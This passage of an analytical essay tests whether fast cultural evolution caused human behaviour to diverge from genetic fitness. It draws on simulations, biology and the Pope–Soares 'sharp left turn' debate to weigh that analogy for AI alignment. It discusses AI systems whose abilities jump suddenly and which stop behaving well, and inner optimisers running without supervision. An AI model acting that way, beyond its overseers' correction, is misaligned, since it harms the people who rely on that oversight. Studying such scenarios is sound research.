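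This solution works only if people are dissatisfied with behaviours that lower their fitness. Someone who copies a neighbour's choice of mushroom and is sick that evening has a reliable sign that the choice was bad. But a couple who copy their neighbours and stop at one child can soon judge whether they have more money and sleep, and may be satisfied even if stopping lowers their fitness.

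## Simulations that vary the speed of culture relative to genes

A programmer can make culture evolve faster in a simulation and leave everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real culture. Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000) did this in *On meme-gene coevolution* to explore an idea of Susan Blackmore's about memes, Richard Dawkins' word for information that people copy from one another by imitation. She had argued that memes evolve faster and faster until genes can no longer keep up, and that memes which spread well but harm their carriers' genetic fitness should then become common.

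### Two sets of switches

The model has 64 genes and 64 memes, each either on or off. One arrangement of the genes represents a whole population of identical people, and one arrangement of the memes represents its culture.

Each gene contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the genes' overall fitness. Its contribution depends on its own state and the states of *K* other genes and *C* memes. *C* therefore sets the coupling, meaning how strongly a change in culture alters which genes are fit, and vice versa. The program chooses the other genes and memes at random and gives each gene a table with a random contribution for every combination of states. If *K* and *C* are both 1, the contribution depends on three on/off states, so the table has 2³ = 8 entries. The genes' fitness is the average of all 64 contributions. The program calculates the memes' fitness in the same way, from their own tables.

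*On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (Bull, 2020) gives an example of an eight-entry table of fitness contributions for two interacting species. When a gene and the gene linked to it in the same species are both on, the fitness contribution falls from 0.98 to 0.03 if the linked gene in the other species switches on. Switching off one of the first two genes would then raise the contribution to 0.32 or 0.65, depending on which one.

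In each genetic step, the program switches one randomly chosen gene and keeps the change if it raises the genes' fitness, given the current memes. In each cultural step, it does the same for one meme, using the memes' fitness. The speed ratio, *T*, is the number of cultural steps per genetic step. Bull and colleagues ran the program 100 times for each combination of *K*, *C* and *T*, with 5,000 genetic steps per run.

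The two sets of tables are unrelated, so a change that helps the memes is no more likely to help the genes than any other random change. Culture's inner objective is therefore unrelated to genetic fitness at every speed. Varying *T* can show the effect of speed under that condition, but not what the effect would be if culture's objective were closer to fitness.

### What happens as culture speeds up

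When coupling was low, the speed of culture made no significant difference, and both genes and memes reached high fitness. Speed began to matter once *C* was above about 2.

| Speed of culture relative to genes | Effect on genes | Effect on memes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/30 | None | None |
| 1/30 to 1/10 | Growing harm | None |
| 1/10 to 10 | Growing harm | Growing benefit |
| 10 to 30 | Genes stop improving | Growing benefit |
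| Above 30 | Genes stop improving | No further benefit |

The harm was greater when coupling was stronger. At worst, the genes' fitness was about 0.5, the same as if every switch had been set by a coin toss.

A culture thirty times slower than the genes can still harm them, because the next cultural change can come before the genes have adapted to the last one. Each meme affects *C* genes on average, so when a meme switches, about *C* genes get new fitness contributions unrelated to their old ones. Suppose that *C* is 5 and that the genes' contributions average 0.7. The five new contributions average 0.5, so the genes' fitness falls by 5 × 0.2/64, or about 0.016. The genes could repair this loss given enough time, but each genetic step tests a switch in only one randomly chosen gene, and 30 steps test only about 24 of the 64 genes. When culture is ten times faster than the genes, it can change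 several times before the genes have had one chance to respond.

Speeding up culture further makes little difference because the genes' average contribution can't fall much further. When it is 0.52, the same cultural change lowers it by only about 0.0016.

Bull and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition, a sudden shift like the freezing of water. I think it is more gradual. They count the range from culture evolving thirty times slower than genes to ten times faster as 40 rates, but culture's relative speed increases 300-fold over that range.

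### Giving the genes a veto

In a second experiment, Bull and colleagues block, with probability β, any cultural change that would raise the memes' fitness but lower the genes'. This follows another of Blackmore's suggestions, that the human brain evolved partly to reject harmful memes, much as the immune system rejects viruses. When β is 0 the model is the same as before, and when β is 1 culture can change only in ways that do not harm the genes.

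The genes became fitter as β rose, and at the highest values they were about as fit as genes with very low coupling. But when culture was fast, a moderate β helped very little. The genes gained a sustained benefit only when the veto worked more than about 70% of the time.

A rough calculation shows why partial control fails. Suppose culture takes 39 steps for each genetic step, a speed Bull and colleagues tested. If the veto works half the time, harmful changes get through about as often as they would at 20 steps with no veto, which is still well above the speed at which genes stop improving. To cut them to the equivalent of 10 steps, the veto must work with probability β = 1 − 10/39, or about 0.74. This only roughly matches the 70% figure, because a vetoed change will be followed by attempts at others. The 70% figure is specific to this model and these speeds, and there is no reason to expect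 the same figure for people.

The veto affects which cultural changes are possible, but not how often they are attempted. At the same *T*, the genes can end up near chance or well adapted, depending on β. So even in the model that seems to best support the idea that speed causes divergence, speed is harmful only when culture is free to conflict with genetic selection.

A high β protected the genes but almost stopped culture from evolving. This is partly because the tables were random, so few changes were good for both genes and culture. Many real inventions, such as cooking pots, can spread easily and also help their users raise children.

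The veto also works unrealistically well, because the program can check immediately whether a cultural change will lower the genes' fitness. People have no such information about a habit like having small families. Bull and colleagues suggest that the need for strong control could help explain the large human brain, but the model doesn't include brains or any fitness penalty for a stronger veto.

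### Why this model has a threshold

In the moving-optimum model, doubling the speed of change doubles the steady lag, and the genes eventually evolve as fast as the optimum moves. In Bull and colleagues' model, fast culture instead stops the genes from improving at all. The random tables are the main reason for this difference.

When an optimum moves a short distance, earlier adaptation is still useful. If birds have evolved to lay five days earlier and the best date then becomes another day earlier, they are still closer to it than they would have been without that change. But when a meme switches, the affected genes' new contributions are unrelated to their old ones, so their earlier gains are lost. *Artificial Symbiogenesis and Differing Reproduction Rates* (Bull, 2009) gives the same explanation for two species that evolve at different rates: the slower one cannot track its constantly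 moving fitness peaks.

The thresholds for genes and memes mirror each other because only *T* distinguishes the two sets. Genes that evolve thirty times faster than memes are in the same position as memes that evolve thirty times faster than genes. Faster genes would therefore keep culture from improving, just as faster memes keep genes from improving.

Bull's *On Coevolution* later let the two sides differ. With 100 switches on each side, a species usually did worse if its partner changed several switches at once, and better if its partner's switches had more links to one another. Genes and culture surely differ in such ways, so thresholds of 1/30 and 10 are unlikely to apply to them.

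The effect of relative speed also depends on the number of switches. Bull and colleagues found little difference when they doubled the number to 128, and Bull found that the slower side still did worse with 100. With only 20, relative speed had almost no effect, probably because small systems soon reach an arrangement that neither side can improve with a single change. After that, how often each side tries makes no difference.

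*Sex and Coevolution* (Bull, 2019) simulated species that carry two copies of each gene and reproduce sexually, as humans do. With 20 switches, the slower of two such species became fitter as its partner sped up, but only for a few combinations of *K* and *C*. With 100 switches, a faster partner generally harmed sexual species more than asexual ones.

According to the "Red King" hypothesis, when two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one can gain the larger share of the benefits. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that this advantage can reverse when interactions involve more than two individuals.

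The original model also leaves out lifetime learning. Bull and colleagues thought that genes might keep up with culture if individuals could learn as fast as culture changed. Bull's 2020 study added a simple kind of learning, in which an individual tries up to five more random changes and selection acts on the average of its inherited and learned fitness. Learning usually did not significantly change the effect of a faster partner, but in one strongly coupled case with 100 switches, more learning typically cancelled the harm. Individuals learn only once per genetic step, however often the partner changes, so the study does not test whether learning at the speed of culture would protect the genes.

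### Coupling that pulls culture towards the genes

In Bull and colleagues' model, stronger coupling between genes and culture makes fast culture more harmful because the links have random effects. If genes instead bias culture in a direction that increases genetic fitness, stronger coupling can make fast culture less harmful.

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes a debate in which Chater, Reali and Christiansen argued that people could not have evolved genes for features of language that change quickly, because such features are a moving target. Simulations in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* gradually increased the speed of language change from zero. Genes suited to the current language did well while it was stable, but neutral genes, which favour no particular form of language, became more common as change sped up. Faster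 change thus favoured genes that leave more to learning, which cannot happen in Bull and colleagues' model.

de Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, varied both speed and coupling. Their language has two forms. Generalists learn both equally well, while specialists are better at one and worse at the other. They calculated the chance that the descendants of a single specialist would take over a population of generalists.

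This chance fell gradually as culture changed faster. In a population of 500 whose language changed about once in ten generations, it was about a third of its value without cultural change. In a population of 15,000 whose language changed every two generations, it was about a tenth. Both cultures changed slowly compared with modern ones, so the results do not show what would happen if culture changed many times in a generation.

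Stronger coupling helped the specialists because their presence kept the language in their preferred form for more of the time. Suppose specialists have a fitness of 1.1 when the language is in that form and 0.9 when it is in the other, while generalists always have a fitness of 1. If specialists make up 20% of the population and their influence is proportional to their numbers, the language is in their preferred form 60% of the time. Their average fitness is then 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02. With stronger influence (an exponent of 3 instead of 1 in de Boer and Thompson's formula), the language is in that form 77% of the time, and their average fitness is about 1.05.

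In a simulation by Azumagakito and colleagues, language also moved towards its speakers' inherited abilities. They measured how much past changes in genes helped to predict future changes in language, and vice versa. Over long periods, genes and language influenced each other to a similar degree.

In *Replicator theory of coevolution of genes and memes*, Kvasnička links genes and memes more closely by making each individual a pair of one gene string and one meme string, and selection acts on the pair as a whole. Memes can also pass between individuals, but only from a fitter pair to a less fit one. Kvasnička raised the probability that controls these transfers from 0.5 to 0.95, which under the program's rules increases the average number of attempts per round from 1 to 19. Cultural improvement sped up, while the genes' own part of fitness was hardly affected. The genes improved much more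 slowly only when the cultural part of fitness had too much weight in selection.

Fast culture may have been harmless in Kvasnička's model because each gene was linked to only one meme, rather than because culture shared the genes' interests. Bull and colleagues also found that speed made no difference when coupling was that low. A fairer test would raise the number of links while keeping the shared fitness.

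### When genes and culture have opposite goals

Best (1999), in *How culture can guide evolution*, set genes and culture against each other. He began with Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which learning helps genes find a rare useful combination, and replaced individual learning with imitation. When genes and culture had the same goal, imitation also guided the genes towards it, and the population reached it faster than with individual learning. But the useful genes took longer to become fixed, as if culture were storing the solution.

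Best then gave culture the opposite goal and added individual learning to the genetic side. Culture was "no real match" for this combination, and only an extremely powerful form of social learning could produce even a draw. How well social learning did depended heavily on the ratio of teachers to learners.

The two models set up different contests, so this result does not necessarily contradict Bull and colleagues. In their model, genes could change only between generations, whereas Best's also included individual learning, a fast process that worked towards the genetic goal. That goal was fixed in Best's model, while Bull and colleagues' memes kept changing which genes were fit. So a fast culture that conflicts with the genetic goal does not necessarily win, particularly if another fast process opposes it.

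In *Can memes drive genes?*, Blok (2001) looked for the conditions under which culture that spreads horizontally can dominate genetic evolution. The essential condition was that people interact in small groups or neighbourhoods. Blok also required culture to compete with genes, but only to make the effect testable, because an observer cannot easily tell which is responsible if both favour the same behaviour. Small groups may matter because a habit can spread to everyone in them, leaving nobody nearby without the habit to outreproduce those who have it. If so, mass media could speed up culture while weakening one of the conditions for it to dominate.

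Culture may also slow genetic evolution by lengthening generations. In Marriott and Chebib's *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016), useful genes spread more slowly per day among agents that learned socially. These agents' generations also passed at about half the usual rate, and Marriott and Chebib concluded that culture had probably slowed genetic evolution per day but not per generation. The slower spread had at first looked like the hiding effect, in which learning weakens selection.

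### From switches to people

Perreault's data suggest that artefacts change a few dozen times faster per generation than animal bodies. This is above the factor of ten at which genes stop improving in Bull and colleagues' simulations, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Perreault measured how much traits changed, while *T* counts attempted changes, many of which fail.

Coupling is even harder to estimate. None of these studies measures how many human genes gain or lose value when a particular custom changes. The genetic response to dairying shows that at least some genes can adapt to a cultural change that lasts long enough. A change in musical fashion presumably affects the value of very few genes. A single value of *C* for all human culture would hide such differences.

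We also cannot use the simulations to estimate how many descendants a real person loses. The value that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in the switch model is an average of random numbers and is not calculated from births or deaths. Some of these programs were designed to allow divergence. Marriott and Chebib's *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence* (2016) argues that any acceptable model must allow genes and culture to diverge when selection pulls them in different directions. That requirement is sensible, but it means that divergence in the program is not evidence of how often it happens in human populations.

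## Was speed the cause of the human divergence?

Bull and colleagues could rerun their simulation with a slower culture and see whether the genes did better. Human history happened only once, so premise 3, that the difference in speed caused the divergence, needs a different kind of test. One approach is to work out how the divergence came about and which parts of the process depended on speed. Another is to look for fast inner loops elsewhere, in animals, earlier human societies and the cells of the body, and see whether they diverged too.

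### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against Nate Soares's use of the jump in human abilities as a precedent for AI. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean that an AI system's abilities rise suddenly and it stops behaving well as a result.

In Pope's account, human brains improved smoothly as they grew larger, but this mattered little for a long time because nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on a useful share of what they had learned, each generation had better material to learn from than the last, and knowledge accumulated at what Pope estimates was 100,000 times the pace of genetic evolution. This did not require a better learning mechanism, because brains already learned quickly before culture began to preserve what they learned.

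A difference in speed is therefore not enough to produce the jump, even on Pope's account. If a chimpanzee's brain also makes two small adjustments a second, it makes nearly 1.6 billion of them in a 25-year generation, more than the 1.2 billion that Pope counts for a person in 20 years. Chimpanzees have presumably had this ratio of adjustments to generations for millions of years without building cities.

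Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism:

- Deliberately build an inner optimiser, a learning process with an objective of its own, and leave the designer's aims out of that objective.
- Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process.
- Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Humans fit this description. A brain learns from rewards, such as the taste of food, and from errors in its predictions, and neither is defined in terms of genetic fitness. The brain makes over a billion adjustments for each step of genetic selection. Genes also don't correct a person's learning when she is failing to learn what would be best for her fitness. Pope thinks building an AI system this way would be dangerous, and compares it to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps.

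### From abilities to divergence

Pope mainly explains the jump in human abilities, which is different from divergence from fitness. Accumulated knowledge can help people raise children as well as it helps them do anything else. It explains why people can now do so much more than their ancestors, but not why they use these abilities to have small families.

Pope gives a separate, much shorter explanation of the divergence. Soares argues as though evolution had trained people in one environment and then moved them to another. But each person starts learning from scratch, so a forager's child and a child in a modern town are more like two runs of the same learning program on different data. Pope therefore thinks the mismatch between human values and fitness was easy to predict. Selection shapes the learning process, but what a person learns depends on their surroundings, and nothing keeps the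 result in line with fitness when those surroundings change.

The speed ratio is only a small part of this explanation. A child has to learn fast enough to pick things up from its surroundings while it is growing up. But if those surroundings are new, and the rewards it learns from no longer correlate with having descendants, it may diverge from fitness whether its brain makes two adjustments a second or two an hour. The missing objective and the missing supervision explain most of the divergence. The billions of extra adjustments matter mainly because they help explain how the surroundings changed so much.

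### Did culture widen a channel or start a new search?

Jan Kulveit disputes the first step of Pope's account, the claim that animals had almost no way to pass on what they learned. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. He argues that if passing on more had been so valuable, selection would have expanded animals' ability to do so long before humans appeared.

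Mirror neurons are weak evidence, because the monkeys that have them rarely learn new skills by imitation. As one critic pointed out, a dam or a hormone also can't convey much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answers that the language needed to convey it is a discovery too, and that a discovery can arrive suddenly long after the capacity to transmit it has developed. He imagines a world in which repeating a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Its inhabitants might be able to pass on 128 bits for a million years, but nothing would happen until somebody found the right string.

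He sees culture as a new evolutionary search in which ideas compete to be copied, run on many brains at once and outlive them all. He also doubts that anyone can reconstruct how it began. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), which discusses his essay, reports no agreement on whether the decisive innovation was symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Humans have since gone through some ten thousand generations of genetic evolution under conditions that culture shaped. An unusual human trait, such as a child's capacity to absorb knowledge, may therefore be a result of culture rather than its cause.

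The two accounts reach much the same conclusion about the jump in abilities, but they differ more on divergence. If culture only let more information pass between generations, it would pass on whatever brains had already found rewarding. If culture is a search process of its own, ideas spread according to how readily people copy them, a standard that genetic selection did not set. A comment in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* similarly argues that the brain's reward circuitry has changed little in recent times and that culture has evolved on top of it, sometimes exploiting it and sometimes cooperating with it.

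Exploiting and cooperating can be equally fast. Unlike Pope's account, Kulveit's explains why the inner loop might have acquired a new direction when culture appeared. But it doesn't explain why that direction should be towards small families, or why the change took so long.

### How strict are the three conditions?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that Pope asks for far too much. He says an inner optimiser that arises by accident behaves just like one built on purpose, and its objective is unlikely to match human values exactly because nobody knows how to specify them. The figure of billions seems arbitrary to him, since the inner process only has to be better at the relevant kinds of optimisation. He adds that supervision can fail because it is too weak, even when it is present.

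The models in the two previous sections support him about the billions. In Bull and colleagues' simulation, the genes stopped improving once culture was ten times faster, and the moving-target model has no threshold. But the same models don't support the idea that being better is enough. At a given speed, how well the genes in Bull's simulation did depended on how closely they were linked to culture and how often they could block its changes.

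On supervision, Mowshowitz argues from history that fitness has always limited what culture can do, and did so much better when culture changed slowly. Earlier societies had customs that were terrible for reproduction, such as monastic celibacy, but these never spread widely. Today far more people belong to cultures with very few children.

This is the most direct argument for speed in the whole exchange, and it is open to an obvious difficulty. Child mortality, schooling, pensions and contraception changed in the same period as the speed of culture, so comparing then with now can't separate their effects. The monasteries are also an awkward example. They have lasted for more than 1,500 years by recruiting other people's children, which shows that a slow culture can sustain a practice whose followers have no children at all. (A younger son who became a monk did leave more land for his brothers,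 so his genes may have lost less than it seems.)

Mowshowitz also argues that AI development can recreate the human mechanism. AI systems that contribute to AI research resemble people working out how to train other people, and AI systems that seek out new training data resemble adults preparing lessons for children. Pope had already named both as possible sources of rapid progress, but he expected smaller jumps from them because neither would make use of a vast amount of learning that had previously gone to waste.

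Pope replied that Mowshowitz had mistaken the purpose of the list. It sets out what would repeat the human jump *by the same mechanism*, and he never claimed that it covered every way AI systems could go wrong. He rates the resemblance to human culture as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. But he distrusts resemblance as a guide, and would rather build a causal model of each process and carry over only the parts they share. Mowshowitz conceded that he had read one of Pope's statements too strongly, but still could not see why the parallel required a factor of billions.

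What remained was a disagreement about evidence. How far the human jump supports a general tendency towards such jumps depends on a ratio:

P(human jump, if there is a general tendency) / P(human jump, if there is none)

Pope thinks both probabilities are close to 1, because the particular circumstances of human evolution guaranteed the jump. The ratio is then 1, and the human case is no evidence either way. Mowshowitz imagines a different history, in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. That history would have reassured him about AI, so he reasons that the actual one must be a reason for more concern. Pope considers the imagined history almost impossible.

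Mowshowitz's logic is right, but the jump may be only tiny evidence for a general tendency. If the jump was 95% likely without any such tendency, the likelihood ratio can be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The same reasoning applies to premise 3. If fixed rewards and changed surroundings would have led to divergence anyway, the fact that humans diverged is very little evidence that a high speed ratio tends to cause it, so we need other cases to test the premise.

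### A designer who goes away

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he draws a more worrying lesson from the human case. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) replaces evolution with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as a dislike of injury and a liking for sugar. She tests the humans in the Africa of that time and adjusts the design until each one behaves in roughly the best way for their own fitness. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

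People still have the drives that natural selection gave them, but they now also have ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, which did not exist when those drives evolved. Byrnes attributes this to a cycle that needs no outside help. People produce ideas, keep the ones that seem to work, and build on them. This changes their surroundings, which in turn changes their behavior, and nobody corrects them.

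Pope describes a bottleneck that culture removed once, whereas Byrnes treats the cause as still at work. He expects that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she came back.

He also notices that newer inventions tend to satisfy innate drives more directly than whatever they replaced, which could give culture a consistent direction. Sweet products can sell without vitamins, for example, and may be cheaper without them. If people keep choosing whatever satisfies an old drive most easily, products may gradually stop providing the benefits that the drive once secured. A faster search would then take culture further in the same direction, instead of back and forth as with fashions in guitar music. But the tendency is far from universal. Many people enjoy looking after children, and culture has produced fertility treatment for them as well as contraception.

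In the story, Byrnes assumes that Ev's creatures barely evolve during the 100,000 years she is away, a simplification that matters a good deal for premise 3. Real selection continued throughout. A gene whose carriers leave 1% more descendants can go from 1% of a population to 99% in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, and 100,000 years is more than four times as long. Selection had time to respond to cooking and clothing, and it did respond to dairying. Only the changes of the last few centuries have been too fast for selection to make much difference. Speed matters because it determines which changes go uncorrected, and for how long.

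*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tries to combine these views in the idea of "slack", the room that an inner learning process has before the outer process corrects it. Slack depends on the time between corrections and on how informative they are. Selection, for example, depends on how many descendants a person left, not on what she was thinking. Slack is a better predictor than the speed ratio, since a fast learner under constant correction has hardly any slack. By this definition, culture must have increased slack, because learning could now go much further before selection corrected it, yet the essay describes culture as having reduced the slack between generations. Slack is closer to a limit on divergence than a prediction of it, since a learner with plenty of slack may still do what is best for its fitness.

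### The dispute since 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the human analogy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *A lot of people want kids* addresses the objection that many people want children. In its example, parents gladly accept a safe treatment for their children that does nothing to propagate the family's DNA. It concludes that people care about having families and not about their genes. Like Soares's earlier thought experiments, this argument is about what people aim at, so it doesn't bear on whether speed caused their behaviour to diverge.

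*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book offers an extended metaphor rather than a theory that data could refute. That may be true of the book's forecast for AI, but premise 3 is testable. If a high speed ratio is enough to cause divergence, fast inner loops should generally diverge.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably make every adult want something as abstract as the spread of its genes, because genes build a brain indirectly and the brain then develops in whatever environment it meets. If so, Pope's condition about the missing objective holds for every animal that learns, so it cannot by itself explain why humans diverged and other animals did not.

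*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* emphasises control, using dogs as its example. Dog breeders choose the animals' surroundings as well as which of them reproduce. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. This happened even though breeders put no concept of a good companion into the dog's genome.

Dogs probably learn about as fast as wolves, so a slower inner loop can't be what made them friendly. But breeders' control came with a faster outer loop, because dogs can breed within a year or two of birth and breeders select them far more strictly than nature usually does. Dogs also have no cumulative culture, so their example is encouraging about learners whose knowledge mostly dies with them, but it leaves open whether a breeder could control animals that built on one another's discoveries.

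### Animals that learn quickly

A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food often avoids it from then on. A bee needs only a few visits to learn which flowers have nectar. Learning takes hours to make a lasting change in what an animal eats, while selection takes many generations. Yet this learning normally serves fitness, because illness is a good sign of poison and nectar is a good source of energy. Selection has even shaped what rats can easily learn. They quickly connect illness with a taste, but not with a light or a sound.

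Nobody has measured the fitness shortfall of most animals, so we can't say that they have none. But learning is commonly far faster than selection in nature, and results like those from Uppsala don't seem to be common in these cases. This is hard to explain if premise 3 is read as saying that speed alone is sufficient.

A new environment can make behaviour diverge from fitness without any learning. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Where there is a lit road behind the beach, they crawl towards the road and many of them die. This behaviour is inherited, and the hatchlings have not had time to learn anything, so a fast inner loop cannot be the cause.

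Byrnes compares species in a similar way. Other animals sometimes surprise Ev too when she revisits them, usually because the climate has changed or a new species has arrived. Less often, the animals have altered their own habitat, for instance by digging holes that gradually change the soil. He thinks humans stand out because they changed their own surroundings so fast and drastically. Fast-changing human culture also caught out the turtles.

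### Fast culture before small families

Perreault's estimate that culture changes a few dozen times faster than animal bodies comes from archaeology, so it mostly describes people who lived before modern industry. Humans have had cumulative culture for tens of thousands of years, and for nearly all of that time women who lived through their childbearing years commonly had five or more children. Lasting declines to two or fewer children have happened only in the last couple of centuries.

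Families evidently stayed large for a very long time at a ratio of a few dozen. The timing of the first declines in birth rates doesn't fit well with the idea that speed became decisive once culture accelerated past some threshold, though that is possible. Britain industrialised first, and its birth rate rose as it did so in the late eighteenth century. The first lasting national decline began in France, where industry developed more slowly.

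In the United States, births per woman rose from just over 2 in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s, then fell to below 2 by the mid-1970s. Each change took about 20 years, less than one generation, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. Since most children survived, the rise brought people closer to the family size that would have maximised their fitness, and the fall took them further from it. The inner loop changed behaviour at about the same speed in both cases.

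Fast culture can raise and lower fitness at the same time. According to IFLScience's *Humans Are in the Middle of a Great Evolutionary Transition*, about one in three births in the United States is now by Caesarean section. Some of these operations raise fitness by saving mothers who then have more children, but the same society can lower it by encouraging them to stop at two.

When birth rates fell, people were living in new conditions in which the old drives no longer led to large families. Sex no longer had to result in pregnancy. Status came to depend on long schooling, which delayed parenthood and made each child expensive. Nearly every child survived, so parents who wanted to see two grow up needed to have only two. Culture created all of these conditions quickly, but its speed does not explain why they favoured small families.

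### Immune cells and cancer cells

The body contains evolutionary processes much faster than culture. During an infection, B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, multiply rapidly in the lymph nodes. As they divide, an enzyme mutates their antibody genes at about a million times the normal rate. B cells whose antibodies bind the pathogen more tightly get survival signals from white blood cells called helper T cells, and most of the rest die. The survivors divide and mutate again. After a few weeks, the antibodies bind far better than the first ones.

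More than 400 three-week immune responses could follow one another in a single human generation, yet the B cell evolution within them mostly serves the body. Inherited genes determine the test a B cell must pass, which is to bind the invader and get help from a T cell. T cells are tested too, and those that react strongly to the body's own proteins mostly die while developing. Selection on genes is much too slow to act on a single B cell, but it produced this system of tests in advance, and the T cells work as fast as the B cells they test. The system sometimes fails, causing autoimmune disease.

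Cancer is also evolution among the body's cells, but this process does not select cells for helping the body. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide when it should not, or survive signals to die, leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants can acquire further mutations. Most cancers take years or decades to develop, so the harmful process is the slower of the two.

Some B-cell cancers offer a closer comparison. In most cases of follicular lymphoma, a gene called *BCL2*, which keeps cells alive, has moved next to an antibody gene that keeps it permanently switched on. B cells with this fault can survive without passing the usual test. They are the same kind of cell as the B cells that fight infections, with the same machinery for mutating their antibodies, and differ mainly in what they have to do to survive.

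Animals have also had hundreds of millions of years to evolve defences against cancer, such as repairing DNA and making damaged cells self-destruct. Elephants have far more cells that could become cancerous than humans do, but they have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. Most human cancers appear after people have had their children, when selection for better defences is weak. A slow outer loop can restrain a fast inner one if the conflict between them lowers fitness and recurs for long enough. Modern family size lowers fitness, but it is too recent for selection to have restrained it.

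A tumour normally dies with its host, so each new tumour has to evolve from scratch, just as each animal has to learn from scratch in Pope's account. One of the few exceptions is a facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting. Their numbers have fallen by more than half since it appeared in the 1990s. This tumour's adaptations survive the death of a host. Pope's emphasis on accumulation seems right here, but accumulation made the tumour so harmful only because it was already evolving in ways that hurt the devils.

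The immune system shows that an extremely fast inner loop can stay aligned with a slow outer one, but not that genes could have kept human culture aligned in the same way. Nearly all the cells in a body share the same genes, so a B cell whose death benefits the body still helps copies of its genes survive. Ideas have no such genetic link to the people who hold them.

### Would a slower change have had the same effect?

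These cases are evidence that speed is not sufficient to cause divergence, but it could still have been necessary in the human case. Suppose the fall in world fertility since the 1960s, from about five children per woman to 2.2, had instead been spread over 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. Fertility would have fallen by 0.0007 children per woman each generation. In the earlier illustration, selection on family size raised fertility by 0.1 children per generation, more than a hundred times as much. Even if family size were far less heritable than the illustration assumed, selection would probably have cancelled such a slow decline as it happened.

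So a fall this large had to be fast compared with genetic selection, or it would not have lasted. The fast change came from outside for the turtles, whereas human culture both created the new conditions and spread the new behaviour, so its speed mattered for both.

The lag formula from the moving-target model, *L* = *k*(1 − *b*)/*s*, shows how speed combines with the other causes. Novelty affects *k*, the movement of the fittest behaviour, and control affects *s*, the strength of selection's correction. The direction of learning determines whether compensation, *b*, is positive or negative, and the speed of learning limits its size. If *k* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.0196 (the earlier 0.4/20.4), learners too slow to respond at all have a lag of about 5.1. Two equally fast learners have lags of about 2.6 and 7.7 if *b* is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

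These causes multiply one another, so asking what percentage of the human divergence was due to speed makes no sense. Premise 3 is credible on its weaker reading. Human culture changed conditions and behaviour too fast for selection to follow, and fitness fell because, under those conditions, the things people sought and copied no longer led to as many children.

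## Inner and outer speeds in artificial evolution

A designer can decide how much an agent learns before the next selection step. Premise 4 therefore seems easy to satisfy, since it only requires that artificial evolutionary loops can differ in speed as much as human culture and genes do. But existing systems differ in what they pass on and in what their agents learn to achieve, and many allow surprisingly little time for the inner loop.

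### Agents that learn in memory

Reinforcement learning changes a program's behaviour so that it earns more reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, slow changes to a network's weights produce an agent that can learn quickly from rewards while its weights stay fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one moment to the next.

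One of their tests used a row of simulated slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The agent had a fixed number of pulls to divide between trying out machines and using the best one it had found. After each pull, the network received its last action and the reward. It kept its memory throughout the series, then started afresh on a new row with different odds. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward for a series, which favoured networks that quickly found the best machine.

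With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index won 463.7. But the same kind of network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method, so better weights existed and the slow outer loop had not found them.

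In this outer loop, a training algorithm changes the weights of a single network, which starts the next series of episodes with the new weights. The algorithm does not select among a population, but learning still happens at two speeds. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights change only once every several episodes, and the network's internal state does the fast learning in between.

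*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model with four billion weights. Its system, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task, such as clearing a Minesweeper board. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts the same task again, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its input. The weights change only after the last attempt.

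Each further attempt multiplies the value of a reward by 0.6, so success on the third attempt is worth 0.36 times as much as success on the first. A model can therefore gain by exploring on its first attempt if that helps it later. With the same number of attempts per weight update, LaMer had higher success rates than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 14 percentage points on Minesweeper, 11 on a box-pushing puzzle and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

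In both systems, the inner loop learns from the same reward that the outer loop optimizes. Jiang and colleagues also train the reflections, rewarding each one according to how well the next attempt goes. *MAGE* (2026) adds a population of agents to this kind of training and reports that they adapted well to new opponents.

### Evolving the code around a fixed model

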